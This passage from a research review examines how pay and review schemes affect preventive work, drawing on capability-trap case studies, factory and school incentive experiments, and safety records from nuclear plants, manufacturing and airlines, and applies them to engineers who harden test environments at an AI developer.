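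Sometimes people really are slacking. The split of two hours and four is hypothetical, and if five of the six hours had come from web surfing, the pressure would have been mostly justified. To find out where the hours came from, a manager would have to track both output and the hours spent on prevention.

### A carmaker, DuPont and a BP refinery

The most detailed case is an American carmaker's electronic components division. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) used 64 interviews and company records to compare two programmes there, both led by the same executive.

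The executive began with the factories. One sample product took 18 days to make, and workers or machines were adding something to it for only 0.5% of that time. Managers judged supervisors every day on output per worker, and supervisors kept machines running whether or not anyone needed the parts. Some built up secret stocks. The division began measuring how long products sat waiting, and later trained almost every supervisor and operator in a method for managing bottlenecks. Between 1988 and 1995, the average production time fell from about 15 days to less than one. This freed so much floor space that the company no longer needed two of its five planned new factories.

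The same executive then set out to raise the output of product development by 50% in two years. Engineers had to learn new design software, document reusable parts and pass formal reviews between phases while still meeting their existing deadlines. One engineer said, "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product ..." The reviews were a kind of release gate, and engineers often reported phases as complete when they weren't. None of the engineers interviewed thought the programme had materially changed their job, and managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline.

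Repenning and Sterman attribute the different results mainly to delay. Making a product never took more than a month, so the factory programme could show results within months. Development projects took over three years, and by the time one finished, so much else had changed that nobody could tell what the new process had contributed.

The chemical company DuPont fell into the trap with maintenance. Repenning and Sterman report that in 1991 it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Cost cuts had reduced planned maintenance, breakdowns had increased, and mechanics had moved from prevention to repairs. A team led by Winston Ledet, a manager, built a simulation of this and turned it into a role-playing game. Players who cut maintenance did well at first, but then their plant declined. About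 1,200 people had attended workshops using the game by the end of 1992.

In plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. The average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience. In 23 comparable plants without the programme, costs rose by 7% and pump reliability improved by 5%. Nothing suggests that DuPont chose the plants at random, so those that joined may already have had keener managers. Company-wide job cuts later limited the programme's spread.

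Ledet left DuPont and took the game to other companies, including BP, whose refinery in Lima, Ohio, had fallen into the same cycle after cost cutting in the 1980s. Three employees, none of them a senior executive, introduced the game there in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had already seen this happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by a factor of four. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which its members had known how to do for eight years. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

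After failing to find a buyer at a good price, BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery. Clark USA bought it in 1998 for $215 million and kept it open. The threat of closure makes the results harder to interpret, because some employees left and those who stayed had an unusually strong reason to make the refinery succeed. The figures also come largely from conference papers about the programme, whose writers were probably inclined to see it as a success.

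### Why disaster is only occasional

Most companies that chase quarterly targets don't collapse, though such collapses should be common if the trap is as powerful as these cases suggest. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) tries to explain this discrepancy. It cites a survey in which 78% of executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings, and many accounting studies in which companies that met earnings expectations did well.

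In their model, a company divides a fixed amount of effort between earning revenue now and building its capability, C. Capability changes at the rate

dC/dt = ρ·(effort on capability) − C/τ

where ρ is the productivity of that effort and τ is the average time capability lasts without upkeep. Revenue depends on capability, current effort and random shocks. There is an ideal share of effort to put into revenue, u*, and a level of capability that goes with it, C*. The parameter γ measures how strongly managers move effort into revenue when it falls below target. Leaving out the shocks, the share they put into revenue is

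u = u* × (C*/C)^(γ − 1), up to a maximum of 1

If γ is below 1, managers respond to a loss of capability by rebuilding it, and the company always recovers. If γ is above 1, they respond by shifting effort from capability to revenue. The company then recovers from a bad spell as long as capability stays above a tipping point. Below that point, capability falls towards zero unless managers change how they respond.

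Their simulations use an ideal split of half and half. Solving the equations for that case gives a tipping point of about 7% of C* when γ is 1.25, 38% when it is 1.5, and 72% when it is 1.75. A company that reacts a little more strongly to missed targets can therefore be tipped into decline by a much smaller setback. One simulated company with γ at 1.5 recovered from a temporary 25% fall in revenue, but a 30% fall sent it into decline.

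Managers don't learn from experience where the tipping point is. Someone who cuts training in one downturn and wins praise for it will probably cut more in the next. Studying successful companies can mislead too. In their model, published in *Management Science* in 2016, Rahmandad and colleagues simulated 1,000 companies at each setting. The survivors with the highest γ had very steady revenue and, because they had been lucky, above-average returns.

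In an engineering team, γ would be how readily managers take people off prevention when a launch slips. Tying more of managers' pay to quarterly output would presumably raise γ. Rahmandad and colleagues suggest protecting spending on capability during bad periods, and judging managers partly on the capability they build, even though such judgements are subjective. Their example, General Electric under Jack Welch, relies heavily on Welch's own account. In the worked example, a rule that prevention never drops below 20 weeks would have prevented the decline, but the team would have missed its new target from the first quarter.

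Some cuts to prevention are justified. If the eight engineers take eight weeks from prevention for a single quarter, they can undo the damage in the next by shipping 12 weeks less work than usual. The trade is worthwhile if a deadline makes the eight weeks worth at least 50% more than usual. If the company is going to replace the systems after a year, the engineers keep the whole 25-week gain. The appendix to *Making the Numbers?* similarly finds that a company with a known end date should maintain its capability until fairly near the end and then let it decline. An engineer about to change teams has the same incentive, but the systems will remain after she leaves.

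### How common the trap is

These models show that the trap could happen, but not that it is common. Repenning and Sterman chose the carmaker's two programmes because one was a dramatic success and the other a failure, and they interviewed people after both had ended. They acknowledge the risk of hindsight bias and the limits of studying one company. The failed programme also had simpler problems, such as computers too weak to run the new design software.

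The theory makes testable predictions. The trap should be more likely when improvement takes longer to produce results, when more other things change in the meantime, and when people have less spare time. A fast-growing AI developer probably meets all of these conditions. But the predictions came from comparing the carmaker's two programmes, so that comparison cannot also confirm them.

Landry and Sterman looked for the trap in American infrastructure, foster care, education, prisons and healthcare. They say they offer no definitive evidence and want to encourage further research. They also warn that other vicious cycles can look similar. For example, a company that loses customers may raise prices to cover its fixed costs and so lose more customers, even if it hasn't neglected maintenance.

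Landry and Sterman's best infrastructure example is the Washington metro. Federal inspectors found that it had missed scheduled maintenance and that contractors sometimes had to redo work, and a passenger died in a smoke-filled tunnel in 2015. Other examples are less convincing. The city of Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to save $5 million over two years and caused a lead-poisoning crisis that cost more than $45 million, but that could be one terrible decision. They also note that between 2009 and 2011 the United States spent more on new roads, which added 1% to the network, than on repairing the other 99%. Part of their explanation is that politicians like to open new things. This would produce neglect without any feedback loop, much as an engineer may choose the calendar feature because her reviewers will notice it. To show that the trap was at work, researchers would need evidence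 that growing repairs were pushing out prevention.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the trap directly. *The Renewal Trap* (Chavda, 2026) gives a related mathematical model of businesses that depend on data. In the model, a large stock of useful data can keep results above target while the company collects too little new data to replace it. The company reacts only after results have fallen, when it is too late to recover quickly, and a bigger stock can delay the reaction further. By the same reasoning, if engineers secured a test environment well two years ago, people could fail to notice that nobody has maintained it since.

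*The Perils of Partial Reform* (2026), a study of public organisations, found that those that made internal improvements without outside support did worse than those that changed nothing. This complicates reinvesting in prevention, because a manager who expects results to get worse before they get better could stick with a failing programme. If she watches only output, a failing programme and one that will eventually succeed look alike in the early months. At Lima, managers expected costs to rise and paid attention instead to the improvements the teams were making.

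## Controlled experiments on rewards for measured and unmeasured work

The plants that joined DuPont's maintenance programme may have had keener managers than the plants that didn't, so nobody can be sure how much of their improvement came from the programme. Researchers can avoid this problem with a controlled experiment, in which they choose at random who gets a new pay scheme. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large enough gap between them afterwards can be attributed to the pay. However, most experiments are short and use simple work.

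### Paying for quantity

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) looked for the multitasking problem among 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The workers packed clocks, alarms and GPS accessories, or did simple assembly. According to the 2013 version of the paper, the factories inspected at most 5% of these items and kept no record of who had worked on which, so workers risked little by being careless. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and knew who had worked on it.

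After a period of normal work, usually a day, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each item above an hourly target. The target was on average 24% above normal output, and the bonus came to about 40% of base pay. The other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The two groups then swapped conditions.

Compared with the thank-you letter, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The 72.4% figure depends partly on the statistical method. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so the researchers added a tiny number to every defect rate to analyse percentage changes. They report that the size of this number doesn't affect the result. But the plain averages show a smaller rise of about a third, from 1.2% with the thank-you letter to 1.6% with the bonus. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the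 time.

A bonus can leave the employer better off even if defects rise a lot. If each item can have only one defect, the plain averages imply that a worker who used to make 100 items with 1.2 defects would, under the bonus, make about 116 with 1.9. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the employer gains unless one defect costs as much as 25 good items. Hong and colleagues found that output minus defects rose. A clock factory might be happy with that, but an AI developer probably wouldn't be if the defect let a model out of its test environment.

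Among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0%, and the defect rate rose by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a set amount per item, produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. The version published in 2018 reports the same pattern. Hong and colleagues think the piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could.

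That may be right, but the researchers assigned only the bonus at random. The factories had already chosen flat wages or piece rates, partly to suit their production methods, so the two groups also did different tasks at different companies. Piece-rate workers could have let quality slip long before the experiment began. Salaried engineers seem more like the flat-wage group, which is a reason to worry about giving them a new bonus for something countable.

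### When quality holds up

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List got a less discouraging result. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, workers on a piece rate did better work than workers on a flat wage, although the theory predicts that they would rush. Al-Ubaydli and his co-authors attribute this to workers' beliefs about monitoring. A newly hired temporary worker doesn't know how closely the employer checks her work. If the employer offers a piece rate, she may conclude that it is good at checking, and take more care.

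The workers in Fujian were regular employees, so they were much better placed to know that inspections were rare and that nobody could trace a defect to them. A new engineer at an AI developer might assume at first that someone reviews how she configures a network, then learn within a few months that nobody does.

Other experiments that Hong and colleagues cite fit this explanation. Hossain and List had earlier offered bonuses for quantity at one of the same factories, for tasks where managers could see the quality, and quality didn't fall. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid academic referees to send their reports to an economics journal before a deadline. The reports arrived sooner, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' identities, were as good as before. The comments to the papers' authors, who didn't know who the referees were, became slightly shorter.

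Of these groups, the referees are the most like engineers, because they are experts whose work is hard for outsiders to judge. They cut back a little where their names weren't attached. Most software teams can see who wrote each line of code, which should help with careless work. It helps less with omissions, because the code doesn't show who could have closed a network route and didn't.

### Exam prizes in Kenya

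Those experiments lasted days or dealt with work that an employer could have checked at once. Teaching is more like preventive work in one respect, because what a child learns may matter for decades but exams come every year.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a scheme that a Dutch charity ran in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. The charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools, chosen at random from 100. A school could win if its pupils scored well on the district exams or improved on earlier scores. The prizes included suits and tea sets, and were worth 21–43% of a typical month's salary. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the charity assigned a very low mark to any pupil who missed an exam.

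By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the charity's formula, equivalent to moving an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. But nearly two-thirds of the gain came from more pupils sitting the exams. Pupils who sat them averaged 38 marks, while the formula counted those who missed them as scoring about 13, averaged over the seven subjects. The scheme raised the share of pupils sitting the exams by 7 percentage points. With a gap of 25 marks per pupil, this added about 1.8 marks to a school's average. Better marks among those who sat the exams added only about 1.0.

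In the second year, pupils at the prize schools did no better than pupils elsewhere on a separate exam that carried no prizes. Their teachers were absent about as often as other teachers, roughly a fifth of the time, and set no more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. In the year after the prizes stopped, the gain on the formula disappeared.

This differs from the multitasking problem in the factories because the unrewarded work didn't get worse. The teachers seem to have added some exam coaching to their usual work. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the effects on the two exams isn't statistically significant. Glewwe and colleagues point out that a permanent scheme might have encouraged teachers to invest in long-term learning. They also discuss a similar trial in India in which pupils improved on unfamiliar kinds of questions and in unrewarded subjects.

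The Kenyan teachers responded more strongly in the second year. Some hadn't realised until the first prize-giving that pupils who missed the exam counted against them. If an employer rewards a leading indicator, such as the share of known attacks that a test environment blocks, the indicator could therefore work well in a trial lasting one review cycle and become less reliable once engineers understand it.

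The trial is also a reason to be careful with self-assessments. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said the prizes had led them to set more homework, but their pupils reported getting no more than pupils at other schools.

### Pay that forgives early failure

Another way to handle a delayed payoff is to ignore early results. On theoretical grounds, Manso recommends this for work where nobody yet knows the best method. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso tested the idea on 379 people at a Harvard laboratory.

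Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price, colour and recipe. In a letter, the "previous manager" recommended a decent strategy in the business district and added that he had never tried anywhere else. The best strategy was to move to the school and sell a sweeter, cheaper, pink lemonade. Participants who moved without changing the recipe and price could easily do worse, so exploring was likely to reduce their profit at first.

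The researchers varied only how they paid people. Some got a flat wage, some got half of their profits throughout, and some got half of their profits from the last ten periods only. Two more groups were paid the last way, but the experiment would end early for anyone in them whose profits in the first ten periods were too low. In one of these two groups, people whose experiment ended early would receive a payment, like an executive's "golden parachute".

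| Pay scheme | Participants who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of later profits, with a threat of early termination | 45% |
| Flat wage | 60% |
| Half of later profits, with the threat and a termination payment | 65% |
| Half of later profits | 80% |

People who earned a share of all their profits tended to stay in the same location and adjust the old recipe. In the first ten periods, they chose a new location half the time, compared with 80% of the time for people paid only for later profits. People on a flat wage explored a lot but less carefully. Only 55% of them kept proper notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid only for later profits.

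Each of the three main groups had about 50 people, which is enough to be confident that paying for later profits beat paying for all profits. The advantage over a flat wage is less certain. Given the group sizes, the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 38 percentage points. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other institutions have registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, with a planned end date of April 2026. The registry entry lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

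The finding applies best to safety research, such as work on a new detector for misbehaving models. Even there, participants had it easier than engineers would. They saw their profits and a customer's comment on the lemonade after every period, and the whole simulated career lasted about an hour. An engineer who is told that this year's failures won't count has to trust the company to keep that promise next year.

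### Outcome bias

Pay schemes that rely on a manager's judgement need managers who can judge a decision without being swayed by luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that people have trouble doing this. In five studies, undergraduates read about decisions that other people had made under uncertainty, such as medical choices and bets, and learned how they turned out. The students rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

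The first of these studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it online with 692 and found the bias again. In their version each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could compare a good and a bad ending to the same story.

Unlike the students, managers usually don't know everything the engineer knew, so the outcome gives them some evidence of how well she worked, and it is reasonable to use it. But it would be a mistake to give it much weight when failures are rare. In the earlier example, good hardening cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 4% to 2%. If a manager lowers an engineer's grade by one step after a breach and otherwise ignores how careful she was, good hardening raises her expected grade by only 0.02 of a step.

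Baron and Hershey also found that students thought better of a bet when the option the person had turned down went badly. A reviewer of preventive work normally can't make that kind of comparison, because she can't see what would have happened without the work. Engineers could sometimes show her by running the same attack against the hardened test environment and a copy of the old one. She could then compare two outcomes instead of judging an uneventful year, although the comparison wouldn't mean much unless the attack was realistic.

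### Credit for preventing and for fixing

Evidence of outcome bias doesn't show whether reviewers favour people who fix problems over people who prevent them. The carmaker's project leader who rose through last-minute rescues is one example, but people who are good at rescues may also have other skills that help them get promoted. A direct test would have reviewers set ratings or bonuses after reading two accounts of the same weakness. The engineers in the two accounts would be equally skilled and work equally hard, but one would remove the weakness before it caused harm and the other would repair the damage afterwards. Experiments of this kind are hard to find, and the closest ones test somewhat different things.

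Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, found that people think an action deserves more praise if it goes beyond a person's duty. This could favour engineers who respond to emergencies over those who prevent them, because giving up a weekend to contain a breach plainly goes beyond the job, while closing unneeded network routes looks like something an engineer should do anyway. The finding could also help an engineer whose job is to build features but who hardens the test environment unasked. A safety specialist would be the most likely to miss out on praise, because everyone expects prevention from her. The experiment didn't test any of these cases or compare prevention with repair.

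Rude and Shaddy asked almost 3,500 American adults about preventing mistakes and fixing them afterwards, in studies that the British Psychological Society has summarised. Some scenarios concerned companies that docked the pay of poor salespeople or gave bonuses to good ones. People didn't consistently prefer prevention or repair. They thought it more important to prevent an undeserved bonus than to correct it later, but when someone was wrongly denied a bonus, they thought correcting the mistake was more important than preventing it.

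These opinions were about pay errors, not credit for engineering, but an engineer who gets nothing for good hardening work has also missed a bonus she deserved. People who are content to correct such mistakes later need a way to find them. A salesperson can point to sales the company forgot to count, but a year later the engineer may have no comparable evidence unless someone recorded which weaknesses she removed.

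### Recognition and money

If a company can't easily measure prevention well enough to pay for it, it might thank people for it instead. The factory experiment gives this some support. The thank-you letter was a single short sentence with no money attached, and output rose by about 9% over the normal work that preceded it. The average defect rate also rose, from 0.9% to 1.2%, although the researchers found no significant increase when they compared each worker with her own earlier record. The letter raised output only among workers on a flat wage. The experiment had no comparison group that went without a letter, so some of the increase could have another cause, such as practice. The researchers also observed the workers for only a few days, and a weekly letter would probably lose its effect.

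Awards can also backfire. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in which Robinson, Gallus, Lee and Rogers offered school students awards for attendance. Promising an award for perfect attendance made no difference to absences, but students who received an award for past attendance went on to miss more days. A follow-up study suggested that the award had misled these students, who may have concluded that they had been attending more than other students or more than the school expected. Similarly, if an AI developer gave a prize to the only engineer who had hardened her test environment, other engineers could conclude that most people don't do this work.

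Gubler, Larkin and Pierce found a drawback to attendance awards at work as well. They studied an industrial laundry company that introduced the awards at one of its plants. PsyPost's *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity* reports their conclusion that such programmes can lower overall productivity. This was not a randomised experiment, so other changes at that plant could have contributed. But it suggests that the multitasking problem can arise without much money, since people can infer from even a small award which part of the job counts.

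Money may improve creative work more than recognition does. Ravi Mehta, who studies consumer behaviour, told the Illinois News Bureau that people who expect recognition from their peers become more cautious and conform, while people offered money for creativity try harder to outdo the competition. Caution might help an engineer check a list of network routes, but it would be less useful when she is trying to think of an attack that nobody has tried.

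### Trying this at an AI developer

None of these experiments involved AI engineers, and none rewarded software quality or security work. Hong and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that needed little training. But a company could adapt their method of secret inspection. It could plant harmless weaknesses in its test environments, such as a network route that leads nowhere, and count how many engineers find and close one. It could then choose at random which engineers have preventive work counted in their next review.

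If the new review raised the share of engineers who closed the planted weakness from 40% to 55%, the company would need about 175 engineers in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. If it measured actual breaches instead, it would need more than a thousand environments of each kind for a year. The figure of 175 holds only if engineers work independently. If they share an environment or tell each other about the weakness, the company would need more engineers.

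Promotions would be much harder to test than small bonuses. The factories in Fujian insisted that every worker have a chance at the bonus, so the researchers had the two groups swap places. A company can't promote someone for one review cycle and then undo it. Engineers also compete with each other in calibration meetings, so a better rating for someone in one group could mean a worse one for someone in the other. Assigning whole departments to each scheme would reduce this problem, but few companies have enough departments for a good comparison.

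The company would also have to run the experiment for longer than one review cycle, since the Kenyan teachers took a year to learn how their scheme worked. At a developer where most of the staff are recent hires, many engineers and managers could change teams in that time. Closing planted weaknesses is also only a leading indicator, so the company could learn that a new review scheme causes engineers to close more of them and still not know how much less likely a serious breach had become.

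## Records from nuclear power, manufacturing, aviation and disaster preparedness

An experiment at an AI developer might run for two or three years, but power stations, factories and airlines have recorded fires, injuries and crashes for decades. Economists have used those records to study how changes in the pressure on a company affect safety. Companies did not come under pressure at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the results.

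Before looking at what companies did, it helps to know how much maintenance is worth paying for.

### When to replace a part that still works

The standard way to work this out is the age-replacement model. An owner replaces a part when it reaches age T, or earlier if it fails. A planned replacement costs cp. A failure costs cf, which includes the new part and any damage. If S(T) is the chance that a part survives to age T, the long-run cost per year is

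(cp × S(T) + cf × (1 − S(T))) / (average running time)

The numerator is the expected cost of each part, and the average running time is the area under the curve S(t) from age 0 to age T.

Suppose a planned replacement costs $1,000, a failure costs $10,000, and a part's chance of surviving to t years is e^(−(t/10)²). This is a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 2, so the failure rate rises in proportion to age. The 10 in the formula is the part's characteristic life in years, the age by which about 63% of parts would have failed.

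An owner who runs every part until it fails pays about $11,300 per decade. The cheapest policy is to replace parts at about 3.4 years, which costs about $6,100 per decade. About 11% of parts still fail before that age, so a breakdown doesn't prove the owner neglected maintenance.

Planned replacement never pays if the failure rate doesn't rise with age. With a constant failure rate λ, the average running time is (1 − S(T))/λ, and the cost per year becomes

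cf·λ + cp·λ × S(T)/(1 − S(T))

The first term is the cost of running every part to failure. The second is the extra cost of planned replacements, which is always positive and approaches zero only as the owner waits longer to make them. Replacing a part before it fails wastes money here because an old part is as good as a new one. By the same reasoning, rebuilding a test environment every year is worthwhile only if the environment gets easier to breach as it ages, perhaps because engineers keep adding network routes. Inspecting it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't, because an inspection can find a breach that nobody has noticed.

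When an owner or manager chooses to replace a part also depends on who pays for failures and how far ahead she looks. A manager who counts only the next year's costs won't replace a 3.4-year-old part. It has a 7.5% chance of failing within the year, so waiting has an expected cost of $750. Replacing it costs $1,000, plus about $100 for the chance that the new part fails. She will wait until the part is about 5.3 years old.

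| Who decides | Age at replacement | Failures per decade | Total cost per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who pays all costs and looks far ahead | 3.4 years | 0.33 | $6,100 |
| Manager who looks one year ahead | 5.3 years | 0.51 | $6,600 |
| Owner who pays a fifth of the cost of failures | 10.9 years | 0.90 | $9,300 |
| Manager who looks one quarter ahead | 21 years | 1.12 | $11,200 |
| Owner who never replaces a working part | Never | 1.13 | $11,300 |

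Looking one year ahead adds only about 9% to the total cost, although the number of failures rises by half. Looking one quarter ahead is almost as bad as doing no maintenance, because even an old part will probably last another three months. The owner who pays a fifth of the cost of failures saves about $1,200 per decade by waiting and costs other people about $4,500.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

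From the late 1990s, American utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Until then, state regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Some people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved instead. She compared changes at reactors that moved to new owners with changes over the same years at reactors that didn't. An earlier version of the study, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013), covers 103 reactors. The ranges in the table come from that version's standard errors.

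| Measure | Change after the transfer | 95% range | Change for the same use of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% |

None of the changes in the second column is statistically significant at the 5% level. Fires are especially hard to study because a reactor has one only about every 14 years. But the plants ran more of the time under their new owners, which created more opportunities for accidents. The improvements in power changes and enforcement actions are statistically significant after adjusting for this extra operating time.

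Hausman's explanation is that downtime became more expensive for the owner. A utility with regulated prices could often pass much of the cost of replacement electricity on to its customers. Running a nuclear plant cost about 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.05 cents for a plant burning fossil fuel. If the fossil plant sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses roughly $450,000 in profit each day it is off. In the 20 fires Hausman checked, output stayed below half of capacity for an average of seven days afterwards, so a typical fire could cost the owner about $3 million before repairs.

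Some of the improvement might have happened even if the plants had not changed hands. Those plants produced only 70% of their capacity in 1996–98, compared with 82% at the others, and their enforcement records were getting worse before the transfers. But the other safety measures show no such decline beforehand, and the gains grew over time. The results also hold when Hausman leaves out any single plant or year.

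Lost profit gives an owner a reason to prevent failures that stop a plant. It gives less reason to store spent fuel safely or secure the site, where neglect may not interrupt production. Worker radiation exposure could have been a partial test of this, since it need not stop a plant either. Exposure fell, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the new owners made a difference.

The records also contain no catastrophe, and owners would pay only part of the cost of one. In 2010 each owner had to buy $375 million of insurance and contribute up to about $112 million per reactor to a shared fund, and the federal government covered claims above that. Hausman (2014) stressed in a London School of Economics blog post that her explanation depends heavily on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. The American regulator has this power and stations inspectors permanently at plants.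 Hausman also warned that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs, because it would have no future profits to protect.

### Injuries in companies under financial pressure

A factory can often keep running after a worker is hurt. This makes injuries a useful contrast with nuclear fires.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied companies whose earnings met or just beat stock analysts' forecasts. Some companies do this by luck, but others do it by cutting spending or pushing staff to produce more. They matched individual workplaces' injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the finances of 868 companies.

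Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reported injury rates about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts than at others. According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured at those companies, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. That is between four and five extra injuries per 1,000 workers.

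At the companies that met or just beat forecasts, injuries were higher where workloads had risen and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. This resembles Stein's prediction that managers will sacrifice things investors can't see. But higher workloads can raise injuries without making people less careful, since people who work 5% more hours will have about 5% more injuries even if each hour is as safe as before.

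Financial pressure can also come from a shortage of cash. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used about 43,700 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009, comparing each workplace with itself over time. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Injuries did not rise before the debt did, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

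Badly run companies may still have both more debt and more injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injury rates at companies with foreign profits fell by about 2.4% relative to similar companies.
- When lending froze in 2007 and 2008, some companies happened to have a lot of debt due. Their injury rates rose by about 3% relative to others.
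- When oil prices rose, companies with oil businesses had more cash. Injury rates fell at their workplaces that had nothing to do with oil.

Cohn and Wardlaw scale these results up to a standard change in cash flow, which gives effects of 8–12%. The changes they observed were much smaller. The oil comparison covers only 150 exposed workplaces at 19 companies, and in the financial-crisis comparison, injury trends already differed between the two groups. But a single hidden difference between companies is unlikely to explain all three results, because they are in the same direction and a company's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others.

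More recent work is consistent with this. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain the power to intervene and can press it to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse under this pressure.

Safety spending may be easy to cut because it is hard to see. Cohn and Wardlaw report that companies don't generally track it, since much of it is time spent training people, checking procedures, or keeping a machine switched off until somebody repairs it. Patterson-UTI, a drilling company that did make an estimate, put its spending on training and safety improvements at $150 million over about a decade, or 7% of its total income. An engineering manager could similarly move two people from hardening to a launch, and no budget entry would show that she had cut prevention.

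### Airlines short of profit

A crash is far more visible than a factory injury, and an airline can lose customers as well as money because of it. Airlines therefore have strong reasons to keep up maintenance even in financially bad years.

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating profit margin the year before, so that the cost of an accident couldn't have lowered the margin. Her accident counts include any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft.

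A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. In this basic comparison, chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about 7% of the time. The relationship is stronger and clearer when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years, which suggests that it doesn't exist simply because good managers achieve both profits and safety.

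In those comparisons, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with about 2.8% fewer accidents at the smaller airlines, 1.8% at medium-sized ones, and 0.7% at the largest, though the result for the largest could easily be due to chance. The study left out commuter airlines, so even its "smaller" airlines were large by industry standards.

Rose also examined incidents, which are effectively near misses: hazardous events that didn't cause serious harm. At the 26 airlines studied between 1981 and 1986, they were almost 30 times as common as accidents. At the smaller airlines, an extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents. At the largest airlines, reported incidents increased with profits. Rose warns that a higher count can be a good sign, because an airline that takes safety seriously may report more of its incidents.

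A later study by a researcher named Madsen found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goals, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% gap between an airline's profits and its goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

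Madsen's result conflicts with Rose's if the airlines far below their goal were also the least profitable. But Madsen measured profits against each airline's goal, while Rose measured the profit margin itself, and an airline can be close to its goal while making very little money. Madsen's result fits well with Caskey and Ozel's. A small cut in maintenance helps a company most when it is just short of a target, and helps little when it is sure to miss. An engineer just short of a promotion may be in a similar position.

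### Why safety held up in some industries

One simple interpretation of these studies is that organizations keep up preventive work when a failure would quickly cost the owner money and inspectors are strong, and do less of it when the harm would fall on other people or come later. The nuclear study fits this interpretation, but we can't tell from one industry which of its features mattered.

Caskey and Ozel provide a better test because they compare conditions within one study. The link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, where unions negotiate for safety measures and help enforce them. It was also weaker in states where an injury added more to an employer's compensation costs, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. All three results support the reading, but they are only suggestive because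 government contractors and companies in unionised industries differ from other companies in many ways.

Cohn and Wardlaw's results show that a company can neglect prevention even when it eventually pays for the injuries. They estimate that each extra injury costs a company about $99,000 through effects such as lower productivity and the higher wages people expect for dangerous work. They advise treating that figure cautiously, since badly managed companies may have both low value and many injuries. But if it is roughly right, companies short of cash were cutting prevention at their own expense. A nuclear plant's owner can see the cost of a shutdown the same day, whereas the cost of an injury is spread over several budgets and years.

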